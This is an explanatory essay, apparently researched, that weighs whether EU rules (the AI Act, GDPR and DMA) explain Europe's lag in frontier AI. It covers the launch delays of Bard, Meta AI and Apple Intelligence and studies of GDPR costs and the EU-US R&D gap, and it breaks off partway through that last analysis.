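# Does EU regulation hold back European frontier AI?

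## What do critics say EU rules do to AI developers, and what do defenders answer?

In late 2026 the strongest AI models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The European Union's best-known developer, the French start-up Mistral, has raised billions of euros to build large language models but leads in neither group. In 2024 American companies produced 40 foundation models, the large models on which developers build products, while Chinese companies produced 15 and EU companies three, according to *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay in Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count of twelve developers that have probably trained a very large model, one that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic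 operations to train, and only one of them is European.

A frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability available, needs money, chips, electricity, researchers and data. Critics say the EU's AI Act, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Digital Markets Act (DMA) make it harder to bring these together in Europe or to sell the resulting models there. Defenders, including politicians who negotiated the AI Act, answer that Europe is short of capital and computing power and lacks a truly single market, and that repealing the laws would not provide them.

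### What the laws require of a frontier lab

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, which are either used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or schooling, or serve as safety parts of regulated products. Most other systems carry few duties or none.

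All of that concerns uses. A frontier lab meets the Act mainly in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation of the model for regulators;
- give developers who build on the model the information they need to do so responsibly;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
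- publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model.

If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that providers only have to "mitigate" systemic risks, not eliminate them.

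These model duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies with models already on the market got two more years to comply. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start the same month, but the Digital Omnibus, the EU's simplification package, postponed them.

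The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, and text collected from the web contains a lot of it. AI developers cannot ask millions of people for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the company's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. A national data protection authority may disagree with the company about that balance. The GDPR also says that a company should collect data for a stated purpose and collect no more than that purpose needs, which is hard to reconcile with training on everything available.

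The DMA applies to far fewer companies. It covers gatekeepers, the companies whose very large platforms the Commission has designated, and requires them, among other things, to open certain features to rivals. A lab that owns no such platform has no duties under it. The DMA can affect how and when new features reach Europeans from Google, Meta or Apple, which put AI into phones, search engines and messaging apps.

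### Three different claims

"Regulation holds back European AI" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

- **EU rules delay foreign products in Europe.** Google's Bard and Meta AI both reached the EU late. A newer case is Apple's Siri AI, which Apple had not switched on in the EU by June 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called that Apple's own decision and said that "nothing" in the DMA stood in the way, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).
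- **EU rules deter foreign labs and investors from working in Europe.** Here the loss is offices, research jobs and money that go elsewhere.
- **EU rules stop Europeans from building a frontier lab of their own.** This is the largest claim, and the one that the model counts above seem to support at first glance.

Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another. If a chatbot launches months late in Europe, users there go without it for that time, but the delay is little evidence of whether a team in Paris or Munich could have paid for a large training run. It might even help that team by keeping a strong competitor out of the home market for a while. Deterrence is a separate issue, because a company can sell to Europe from California for years without hiring any researchers in the EU.

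### How the rules are supposed to do harm

Most critics begin with compliance costs that do not shrink with the size of the company. Philip Meissner, a professor of strategic management, says in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) that a huge company can hire ten lawyers and live with the expense, while for a smaller one "it gets harder and harder". In a survey covered in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply, and 60 percent had not. These companies mostly make applications, though. Ten lawyers would add very little to the expenses of a lab that spends hundreds of millions on computing. The fixed-cost argument therefore applies most to companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and matters for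 frontier labs mainly if the costs put them out of business while they are small.

Legal uncertainty is a more plausible obstacle, because it matters more for larger investments. Meyers, who works at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, argues that AI models need large investments long before they make any profit, so investors have to guess at the rules years ahead. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list and change the test for which models pose systemic risk. When he wrote, it was also unclear who counted as the "provider" of a model. An investor could fund a product believing it was low-risk, and a new classification could then destroy the business case.

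Critics say overlap between the laws makes this worse. Their main authority here is Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) recounts his warning about "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" and unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser* (Science|Business, 2024) includes a passage in which Draghi feared that uncertainty would shut European companies out of "early AI innovations" and add burdens for those developing AI at home. He also saw a problem with restricted data, which is the mechanism closest to a frontier lab's actual work. A summary in Lawfare gives building large datasets for AI training as an example of what the growing number of digital rules makes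 difficult.

Critics and defenders both cite Draghi, perhaps because his views only partly support either side. According to The Next Web (2024), his list of obstacles starts with a lack of late-stage venture capital and weak public spending on research, followed by market fragmentation and complex regulation. For AI, he recommended work on capital, skills and access to a large single market, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. He called the ambitions of the AI Act "commendable". *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, an April 2026 commentary in The Next Web, emphasizes this and argues that Draghi wanted to remove overlaps and channel investment, and never prescribed dismantling existing law.

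That reading fits Draghi's 2024 report better than it fits what he said a year later. Markeviciute (2025) lists a deeper reform of the GDPR and a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules among the main points of a September 2025 conference on his report. So he had moved towards the critics, but the pause he wanted covers AI systems in sectors such as health care and critical infrastructure. He did not ask to pause the Act's duties for models, which are the part that a frontier lab has to deal with.

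The Silicon Continent essay has the same mismatch. It argues that the AI Act and the GDPR together "will lead the continent to miss this transformation". Its best example is an American entrepreneur in Palo Alto who builds software that adapts lessons to each child, and who said he would stay out of Europe. The Act treats such a product as high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes, and bans one feature, the reading of pupils' emotions. The GDPR also limits data collection and automated decisions. This is decent anecdotal evidence that the rules deter developers, but it comes from one founder, who sells an application, and has no direct bearing on whether Europe can train a leading model.

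The most surprising critic in that essay is Gabriele Mazzini, who was the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission. In a September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, he said that ChatGPT appeared when the Council, which represents the member states, was a week from finishing its version of the text. Under "enormous time pressure", legislators then added a section on general-purpose models to a law that the Commission had designed without them in mind. His advice now is to "stop it and undo what already applies", or to change it substantially, and he doubts whether the EU should have regulated AI as a technology at all. Few people know the text as well as Mazzini, so his account of its bad drafting is credible. Bad drafting can explain uncertainty, but he has no special knowledge of how many labs Europe lost because of it.

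Vittorio Colao, a former Italian innovation minister and head of Vodafone, thinks the GDPR has been a problem and the AI Act is too complex, but he supports the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content (Constantin, 2026, *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*).

Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues instead that the AI Act burdens American firms, because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. Fines rise with worldwide turnover, so a company pays on revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of 281.7 billion dollars in its 2025 fiscal year, with a projected 13 billion from AI. She gives the maximum fine as 7 percent of turnover, with lower limits for lesser violations. The 7 percent applies to banned practices; for providers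 of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Chinese firms, with few European customers, escape most of this. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't support the claim that the Act keeps Europeans from building a frontier lab. A burden that falls mostly on American firms should, if anything, narrow their lead over European rivals.

### What the defenders say

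Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs, defend the law in different ways.

In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei bases his case mostly on trust. He argues that people buy household appliances without fear because the appliances carry a European safety mark, and that they will not take up AI widely without a similar assurance. He also sees an advantage in a single regulation that applies uniformly across the EU, while American states are producing a "legislative puzzle" that a start-up can hardly solve. Near the end, he says investment will "undoubtedly" have to accompany the rules, but he does not argue that scarce capital explains Europe's position.

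Tudorache was already pointing to a lack of money in 2020, before the Commission had published its first draft of the AI Act. "Clearly, we are behind in investment," he said in Science|Business' *Europe too 'defeatist' on artificial intelligence*, where he also complained about a shortage of talent and slow immigration reform, and told governments that "ambition without money doesn't work". After the political agreement on the Act, he told The Recursive, an outlet that covers technology in south-eastern Europe, that American companies might win even the new market for AI testing and compliance services because they "benefit from substantially larger investments", which let them grow faster. In a May 2026 interview (Burcă, *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with*), he relied on an analogy with cars, aircraft and medicines, which all face strict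 rules but whose makers still innovate.

He has also conceded more than critics usually notice. In 2020 he said that the GDPR costs smaller companies more, and that his "instinct" was that the law had affected business. In Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* he acknowledged that the GDPR had inadvertently held back medical research. During the AI Act negotiations he attacked the Commission's plan to leave enforcement to national authorities. He said in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache* that companies under the GDPR had met "very different interpretations" from one country to the next, and he wanted one European body instead of 27 regulators.

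He got about half of that. National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, an arrangement that Silicon Continent calls "byzantine" and that Meyers thinks may repeat the GDPR's failure. The AI Office alone enforces the duties on models. Benifei's claim about a uniform law is therefore stronger for a frontier lab than for a start-up that sells hiring software in ten countries.

The Commission makes the same case to foreign companies. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, contrasted the EU's "one AI Act for 450 million people" with the American mix of state laws. He added that on flexibility and innovation "we have to learn from the U.S." In September 2026, Virkkunen argued that the United States is arriving at the same protections through courts and state law, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI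 guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. If she is right, the regulatory gap is shrinking, along with any advantage it gives American labs.

The predictability argument gained unexpected support in 2026. In June, American restrictions cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for some weeks, including for European businesses and governments. According to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), Austria reportedly urged the EU to try to attract Anthropic by promoting Europe's legal stability. Toma doubts that this would work, because a lab that moved its headquarters would still depend on American chips, cloud services and data centres, and the US government could restrict any of them.

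Carme Artigas, the bluntest of the defenders, led the Council's negotiations on the Act as Spain's AI minister and later co-chaired the UN's advisory board on AI. In late 2024 she called the idea that the Act is killing innovation an "absolute lie" that the United States promotes to scare off investment and make European start-ups "cheaper to buy". The Science|Business article that quotes her gives no evidence for that motive. In the same article, Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, agreed that American companies gain from this idea, but he found a "kernel of truth" in it and saw reasons to worry about a "really negative impact" on parts of the field.

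Clark Parsons, chief executive of the European Startup Network, said in that article that European AI companies were leaving London and Paris for San Francisco "almost weekly". He attributed the moves to capital, early customers, talent and better chances of a stock market listing or a sale, rather than to regulation itself. The departures from London support his point, because Britain had left the EU by then and has no AI Act. They are weaker evidence about data protection, since Britain kept its own version of the GDPR. Parsons also had doubts about the Act. He wondered why Europe regulated AI before fixing its financing, and he noted that the technology community treats even light rules as rules.

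The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, that "regulation is not the culprit" and that it is "magical thinking" to expect AI companies to appear once the EU has trimmed the GDPR and the AI Act. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he blames scarce funding and punitive bankruptcy laws, and he also points to talent and universities. In a commentary for Fortune (2025), the venture investor Sten Tamkivi calls complaints about AI rules a "red herring" and argues that what hurts start-ups is the ordinary red tape they meet when they expand across the single market. Even Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, emphasizes investment, public procurement, adoption and scale in Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026).

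Critics and defenders leave many of each other's arguments unanswered. Benifei's argument about trust concerns whether European businesses and citizens will use AI, as does the one Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office makes in Science|Business. On the other side, Meissner also says he cares more about adoption than cutting-edge models, and he thinks Mistral has made progress "despite the regulation". The two sides disagree about whether rules speed or slow adoption, but neither position explains why OpenAI is in San Francisco.

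### Can the AI Act explain where the labs are?

Two of the defenders' arguments do address that question. The first is that the AI Act binds any company that puts a model or system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, a point that all three experts in The Recursive's article stressed. A start-up that moves from Paris to San Francisco must still comply with the Act if it wants European customers, so the Act cannot by itself make either city a better base.

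Defenders are right that the AI Act also applies to American companies that sell in the EU, but a critic can still say that it burdens them at a later stage. A European start-up usually sells at home first, so it faces the Act when it has little money, while an American one can grow in its own market and enter Europe once it has lawyers. The defenders' argument is also weaker for the GDPR, which covers everything a company's EU establishment does with personal data, even data about people elsewhere. A company with no EU establishment is covered only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. A lab in Paris therefore answers to a European regulator from its first training run, while a Californian one may be able to train first and deal with European regulators when it launches.

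The other argument is that Europe was already behind before the Act's model duties began in August 2025, and duties that did not yet apply cannot have imposed compliance costs. In 2024, the United States produced 40 foundation models and the EU produced three. Tudorache was lamenting Europe's place in the AI race as early as 2020.

Critics reply, with some justification, that investors and founders act on the law they expect. Before the Act's adoption, the German AI association KI Bundesverband published a survey in which 73 percent of the venture capital firms expected it to reduce the competitiveness of European AI start-ups. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* reported that digital industry associations had pleaded with legislators not to regulate makers of foundation models "out of existence" or force them to leave. The Palo Alto entrepreneur was likewise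 reacting to high-risk rules that had not yet taken effect. But the survey measured expectations rather than withheld investments, and the industry groups were lobbying. The Commission published its draft only in April 2021, and the section on general-purpose models came out of the rush after ChatGPT's release, so a founder choosing a home for a new lab in 2020 had little reason to fear duties on models. Mistral's founders set up in Paris in 2023, in the middle of the negotiations, when the uncertainty was at its worst.

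The AI Act did not cause Europe's lag in frontier AI, though it may now help sustain it. The GDPR could have contributed to the lag, since it began to apply more than four years before ChatGPT's release and covers personal data in the material labs use to train models. But the timing is weaker evidence against the GDPR than it seems, because OpenAI was founded in 2015, three years before the GDPR applied, and the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already required a legal ground for using personal data.

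## Did EU rules delay Google Bard and Meta AI?

EU data protection law helped delay both Bard and Meta AI. How much of the delay can be blamed on the law depends on when one starts counting and who decided to wait.

### Google Bard in 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023). In May it dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories (Google, *What's ahead for Bard*), but not in the EU or Canada (Tom's Guide, *Google Bard waitlist is gone*, 2023).

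Under the GDPR, a company active across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. This lead authority handles cross-border cases together with the other national authorities. Google and Meta both have their European headquarters in Dublin, so their lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC).

In late May, Google told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June. The DPC replied that it was concerned about how thoroughly Google had assessed the risks, and that the documents lacked information, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In a June statement carried by Silicon Republic, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires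 for high-risk uses of personal data. Google postponed the launch, and Bard opened across Europe on 13 July.

Most of Google's changes in between were to what it told users. It added notices inside the product, a more prominent warning and a fuller privacy notice. The Irish Times (2023) reported that users could also refuse to let Google's reviewers read their conversations, and that Google promised the DPC a report after three months. Neither account mentions any change to the underlying model.

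EU users therefore got Bard just under four months after Americans did, about two months after the May expansion, and about one month after the date Google had planned. Only the last month of this delay resulted directly from the DPC's questions. Google did not tell the DPC its launch date until two months after the American release. It may have spent that time preparing for the GDPR, but that is a guess, and it had other work to do, since the July release also brought Bard to Brazil and extended it to more than 40 languages (Krawczyk and Subramanya 2023, *Bard's latest update*).

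Bard was available from launch in Britain, whose data law is almost the same as the EU's. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Google for its impact assessments in a letter on 15 June, nearly three months after the launch (ICO, 2023). The Irish regulator asked similar questions before the launch. It later opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, the model behind Bard, according to GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models*. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, which is available in the EU.

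### What happened with Meta

"Meta's delay" refers to three separate events. Meta paused training on Europeans' posts, withheld some of its Llama models from European developers, and launched its Meta AI assistant late in Europe.

The training dispute began in March 2024, when Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU. Its legal basis was legitimate interest rather than consent. From 22 May, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* by Meta privacy executive Fratta (2024). On 6 June, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. Meta paused the plan on 14 June, twelve days before the new policy was due to take effect. Axios'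 *Scoop* (2024) described the pause as the result of an order, but Meta wrote of a "request", and the DPC's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed a "decision by Meta".

In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, for a formal opinion. The DPC said it wanted a consistent answer across Europe. Arnal (2025), an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, writes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that other authorities had often objected to the DPC's decisions as too lenient. The Board can overrule the lead authority in such disputes, and the DPC would have risked another one if it had approved Meta's plan alone.

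The Board issued its opinion on 17 December 2024. It did not rule out legitimate interest as a ground for training AI models, and gave national authorities three steps for judging it:

1. Identify the legitimate interest that the company or a third party is pursuing.
2. Ask whether using the personal data is necessary for that interest.
3. Check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

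The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as whether their posts were public and what the company had told them. The Board also warned that if a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully, later use of the model may be unlawful too, unless the model is properly anonymous. It did not decide Meta's case, because judging particular models is the job of national authorities.

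Meta then revised its plan, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked for further changes. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), these included an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on both the training data and the model's output. Meta moved the start of training to 27 May 2025, eleven months later than first planned.

In July 2024, a month after the pause, Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from EU customers because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to offer a larger text-only Llama there. Axios reported that Meta's problem was training under the GDPR, not the AI Act. When Meta released Llama 4 with the same restriction in April 2025, it cited uncertainty about the AI Act instead, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first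 multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*. The restriction outlasted the training dispute, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers still listed it in August 2026, more than a year after the date for resuming training.

Oddly, this restriction depends on where a company is based, not where it sells its product. A start-up in Munich may not build on the multimodal Llama models, but a competitor in Boston may do so, sell the resulting product in the EU and even have developers in its EU office work on it.

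Meta launched the Meta AI assistant in the United States in September 2023. When Meta paused training in June 2024, it said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could only offer "a second-rate experience". Britain got the assistant before the EU did (TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything…except operating in the EU*). In March 2025 Meta began to release it in 41 European countries, at first only as a chat function in six languages (Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025)). EU users could not generate or edit images with it, and Meta had not trained this version on their data (Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations*).

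That last detail weakens Meta's explanation, because the company launched two months before training was due to resume, without the local data it had treated as a condition of launching. The DPC's request made an EU launch less attractive, but evidently not impossible. The launch came about eighteen months after the American one and nine months after the pause.

The wait has since become much shorter. Meta released Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as booking trips, in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)). It reached Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), and the EU on 7 December, three months after the US release (Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026)). EU users can decide in a separate setting whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models (GeekRadar's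 *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026)).

### Apple, and Benifei's remark about the DMA

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European iPhones and iPads that year. It blamed the DMA, arguing that having to make its features work with rivals' products could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that Apple wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to allow competition, as Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* reports.

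The features reached European Macs in October 2024 but European iPhones only in spring 2025, about five months after American iPhones. The GDPR and the AI Act treat phones and computers alike, but the Commission had designated Apple's phone and tablet operating systems under the DMA and not its Mac operating system. So the DMA explains why Apple treated the devices differently. Apple might still have been able to comply and launch on time, as the Commission said it could have with Siri AI in 2026.

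Brando Benifei, the AI Act negotiator, responded to the complaint that unclear rules were keeping new technology out of Europe. He said some applications were blocked, but over "a dispute related to the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act", as Alfieri reports in *European rules an added value also for companies*. He was right about Apple, but most of the cases were about the GDPR.

| Case | Delay in the EU | Law at issue | Who decided |
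|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Just under 4 months after the US; 1 month after the planned date | GDPR | Google, after the DPC's questions |
| Training on Europeans' posts | 11 months | GDPR | Meta, at the DPC's request |
| Multimodal Llama | Restriction still in place in August 2026 | GDPR (2024), then AI Act (2025), going by Meta's explanations | Meta |
| Meta AI assistant | About 18 months after the US | Mainly GDPR | Meta |
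| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About 5 months after the US | DMA | Apple |

He was largely right that the AI Act was not to blame, because its duties for models did not yet apply when the companies made these decisions. The exception is Llama 4, where Meta said it was reacting to duties that were still four months away.

### Is the law at fault, or the way authorities apply it?

Arnal argues that the implementation of the GDPR is holding back innovation, not the GDPR itself. Her main evidence is the comparison with Britain. The British regulator, the ICO, had also asked Meta to pause, as its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirms. Three months later, on 13 September 2024, Meta announced that it would go ahead in Britain, still relying on legitimate interest and an opt-out. The ICO gave no formal approval, and Meta remained responsible for showing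 that its training was lawful. Meta needed another eight months to go ahead with much the same plan in the EU.

Arnal blames the number of authorities. By her count, the national regulators, the German states and the three non-EU countries that apply the GDPR could produce 46 different views. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, the Italian authority moved to ban it, while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations. She wants the Board to have more resources and the power to make quick, binding decisions on such questions.

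The comparison is good because much besides the regulator stayed the same, and Bard's early British launch fits it. But regulation and implementation are harder to separate than her title suggests. The GDPR itself sets up the national authorities, the lead authority and the Board, and her remedy would probably require amending it, so a critic can fairly blame the regulation for the delay.

Still, the British case gives critics little reason to weaken people's data rights, since Britain kept most of them and moved faster. It is a problem for defenders too, because British users also got a simpler way to object and more time to do so. This suggests that much of the protection Europeans gained did not require an eleven-month pause.

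### Do companies delay products to put pressure on the EU?

Axios wrote that the Llama decision set up a "showdown" with regulators, and some of Meta's behaviour fits that reading. Meta changed which law it blamed for the restriction, and kept the restriction after the dispute that had supposedly caused it ended. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's head, Daniel Ek, published a joint letter urging the EU to remove regulatory uncertainty around open-source AI. The restriction also gives European developers a reason to complain to Brussels, because it denies them the model while European consumers can still use products built on it.

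All of this evidence is circumstantial. Meta may have hoped to have fewer legal duties in the EU by licensing the models to nobody there. It has also held products back from places where it had no EU law to fight. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta left Britain, Texas and Illinois, as well as the EU, out of a facial recognition test in October 2024 because it was still talking to regulators there. Meta most likely had real legal doubts and also saw a political benefit in airing them.

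### From late products to weak labs

European users waited some months longer for Bard and many months longer for Meta AI. European firms that wanted to build on multimodal Llama lost more than these users did, because their foreign competitors could use it. But those firms are customers of a frontier lab, not frontier labs, and they can use other open-weight models, including Mistral's and the stronger Chinese ones.

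The delays probably did little to shelter European labs from competition, since OpenAI's ChatGPT was available throughout, apart from about a month in Italy in 2023. A small rival may gain more from access to users than from a few months without Meta AI. In February 2026 the Commission formally objected to Meta's policy of keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp, saying the policy risked blocking competitors from a fast-growing market (Bloomberg's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026)). EU enforcement against that policy could directly help a European developer.

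The dispute over training data bears most directly on a lab's work, but it did not stop Meta from training large models. Meta released Llama 4 before it resumed training on Europeans' posts. Meta said those posts would have helped mostly with European languages and local references, and no European lab owns a social network as large as Meta's.

But European developers also train on text from the web, and the Board's opinion applies to them too. If an authority found their training unlawful, it could be unclear whether the finished model could legally be used. Meta had advertising revenue while it waited eleven months for an answer. Arnal expects such uncertainty to hurt smaller companies more, and a young lab with a single model would have the most to lose. The GDPR could plausibly weaken European labs in this way, but that is an inference from Meta's case. Neither Bard's delay nor Meta's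 shows that a European lab gave up a training run because of the GDPR.

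## How much of Europe's gap comes from regulation, and how much from capital and scale?

A few late launches cannot explain why Europe has so few frontier labs. Explaining that requires weighing EU rules against the other differences between Europe and the United States. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known attempt in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She accepts that Europe is far behind, with its companies making up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73 percent for American ones. But she denies that strict digital law is the cause, and points to four other differences.

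- **A fragmented market.** Member states often apply the same EU rule differently, which makes it more expensive for a digital company to expand from one country to the next.
- **Weak capital markets.** European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks take fewer risks than venture capital investors, who buy shares in young companies and expect many of them to fail.
- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** European laws tend to favour creditors, so failure costs founders more and fewer of them try.
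- **Immigration.** The EU has no active policy for attracting foreign technologists, who have contributed a great deal to the American industry.

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises the evidence for the first three causes, which is about how laws and institutions work. Bradford does not measure how much each cause contributes, and finding four other causes does not show that digital law has no effect. She also reports that large American companies spent about 7.8 billion dollars preparing for the GDPR. AI start-ups often rely on other companies' data, and those in a survey she cites found it more expensive to obtain. Her evidence supports the view that digital regulation is not the main cause of the gap, but not her stronger statement that regulation "is not where the problem lies".

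Her first cause is also partly about regulation. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) blames fragmented and sometimes poor rules, together with the incomplete single market. Law also governs bankruptcy and immigration. So law is part of the explanation even if the AI Act, the GDPR and the DMA are not at fault.

*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a CERRE paper whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, argues that a rule's effect depends on its design. When the EU required a single mobile phone standard, Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders, but the GDPR has not produced the European privacy technology industry that legislators hoped for. The paper also cites research suggesting that the GDPR moved companies from radical innovation towards small improvements, which is worrying if the aim is to build a frontier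 lab.

### What did the GDPR cost?

The best evidence of harm comes from venture capital. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined deals from 2014 to 2019, a period that includes the GDPR's start in May 2018. They used a "triple-difference" design, which works like this:

1. Take the change in funding for European industries that are heavily exposed to data rules.
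2. Subtract the change in less exposed European industries. This removes anything that affected all European start-ups, such as slow growth.
3. Subtract the same difference for the United States. This removes worldwide changes in investors' appetite for data-heavy companies.

The remaining change was a 19.2 percent relative fall in European funding rounds with American investors and no European ones. American investors also led fewer rounds.

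The first version of the paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), only compared European start-ups with American ones, but it gives more detail. Deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent, most steeply for data-related companies and companies raising money for the first time. The drop in deals with American investors reached 26 percent in the first ten months and had shrunk to about 15 percent by the end of 2019. Americans had partly adapted by joining rounds led by a European investor.

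European investors reacted less. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the first version, reports no statistically significant fall among them. That is true of deals they led, but deals with only European investors fell by a statistically significant amount, about 9 percent.

The first version put the loss of American investment at about 1.6 billion dollars a year. That is 10 percent of an average of 55 million dollars a month in each of 24 countries (5.5 million × 24 × 12, or 1.58 billion). The figure is rough because the 10 percent estimate is significant only by a lenient standard. The summary table also gives a lower average for all deals with American investors than for the subset that Americans led, which cannot be right.

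Jia and Wagman, who co-wrote the paper, acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a data policy organisation. That is a reason to check the methods carefully, but the revised version uses a more demanding comparison and still finds a fall. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) had also found negative effects, but the three teams overlap, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

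Another widely used figure is Draghi's claim that the GDPR raised companies' data costs by about 20 percent. It comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used seven years of records from a global cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and used 15 percent less computing. Demirer and colleagues first estimated that a 20 percent rise in the price of data would explain this behaviour, then raised the estimate to 22 percent in a February 2026 revision.

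The same study found that total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because companies spend much less on data than on computing, staff and equipment. Software companies were at the top of that range. Data costs rose less for larger and more compute-intensive companies, which is mildly reassuring for frontier labs, since they are among the heaviest users of computing. But the study left out multinationals and did not measure effects on innovation. The increase in data storage costs also doesn't reflect the legal risk of training a model on personal data.

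There is less evidence about the AI Act. A student thesis covering more than 55,000 AI start-ups found that the number founded in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Commission published its draft in April 2021. It found only a slight and temporary effect from the GDPR. The data end in 2023, so they include the first year of the boom that followed ChatGPT, which was centred on the United States and would have widened the difference even without an AI Act.

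### Does regulation explain only 2 percent of the gap?

In the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) try to measure the causes side by side. They use 627 yearly observations from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how strongly six factors are associated with spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP. They then calculate how much of the difference in this share between the EU and the United States each factor could explain.

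| Factor | Share of the EU-US gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-market fragmentation | 51% | 42.6 to 59.4 |
| Industry mix (share of high-tech) | 48% | 39.5 to 56.5 |
| Public R&D spending | 34% | 26.1 to 41.9 |
| Supply of venture capital | 12% | 5.8 to 18.2 |
| Market size and integration | 8% | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% | −4.0 to 9.7 |

Defenders of EU rules shouldn't quote the last line on its own, because the shares add up to about 155 percent, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors. Capital-market fragmentation therefore doesn't account for "half" of the gap in the ordinary sense, and some of what the method assigns to one factor may belong to another.

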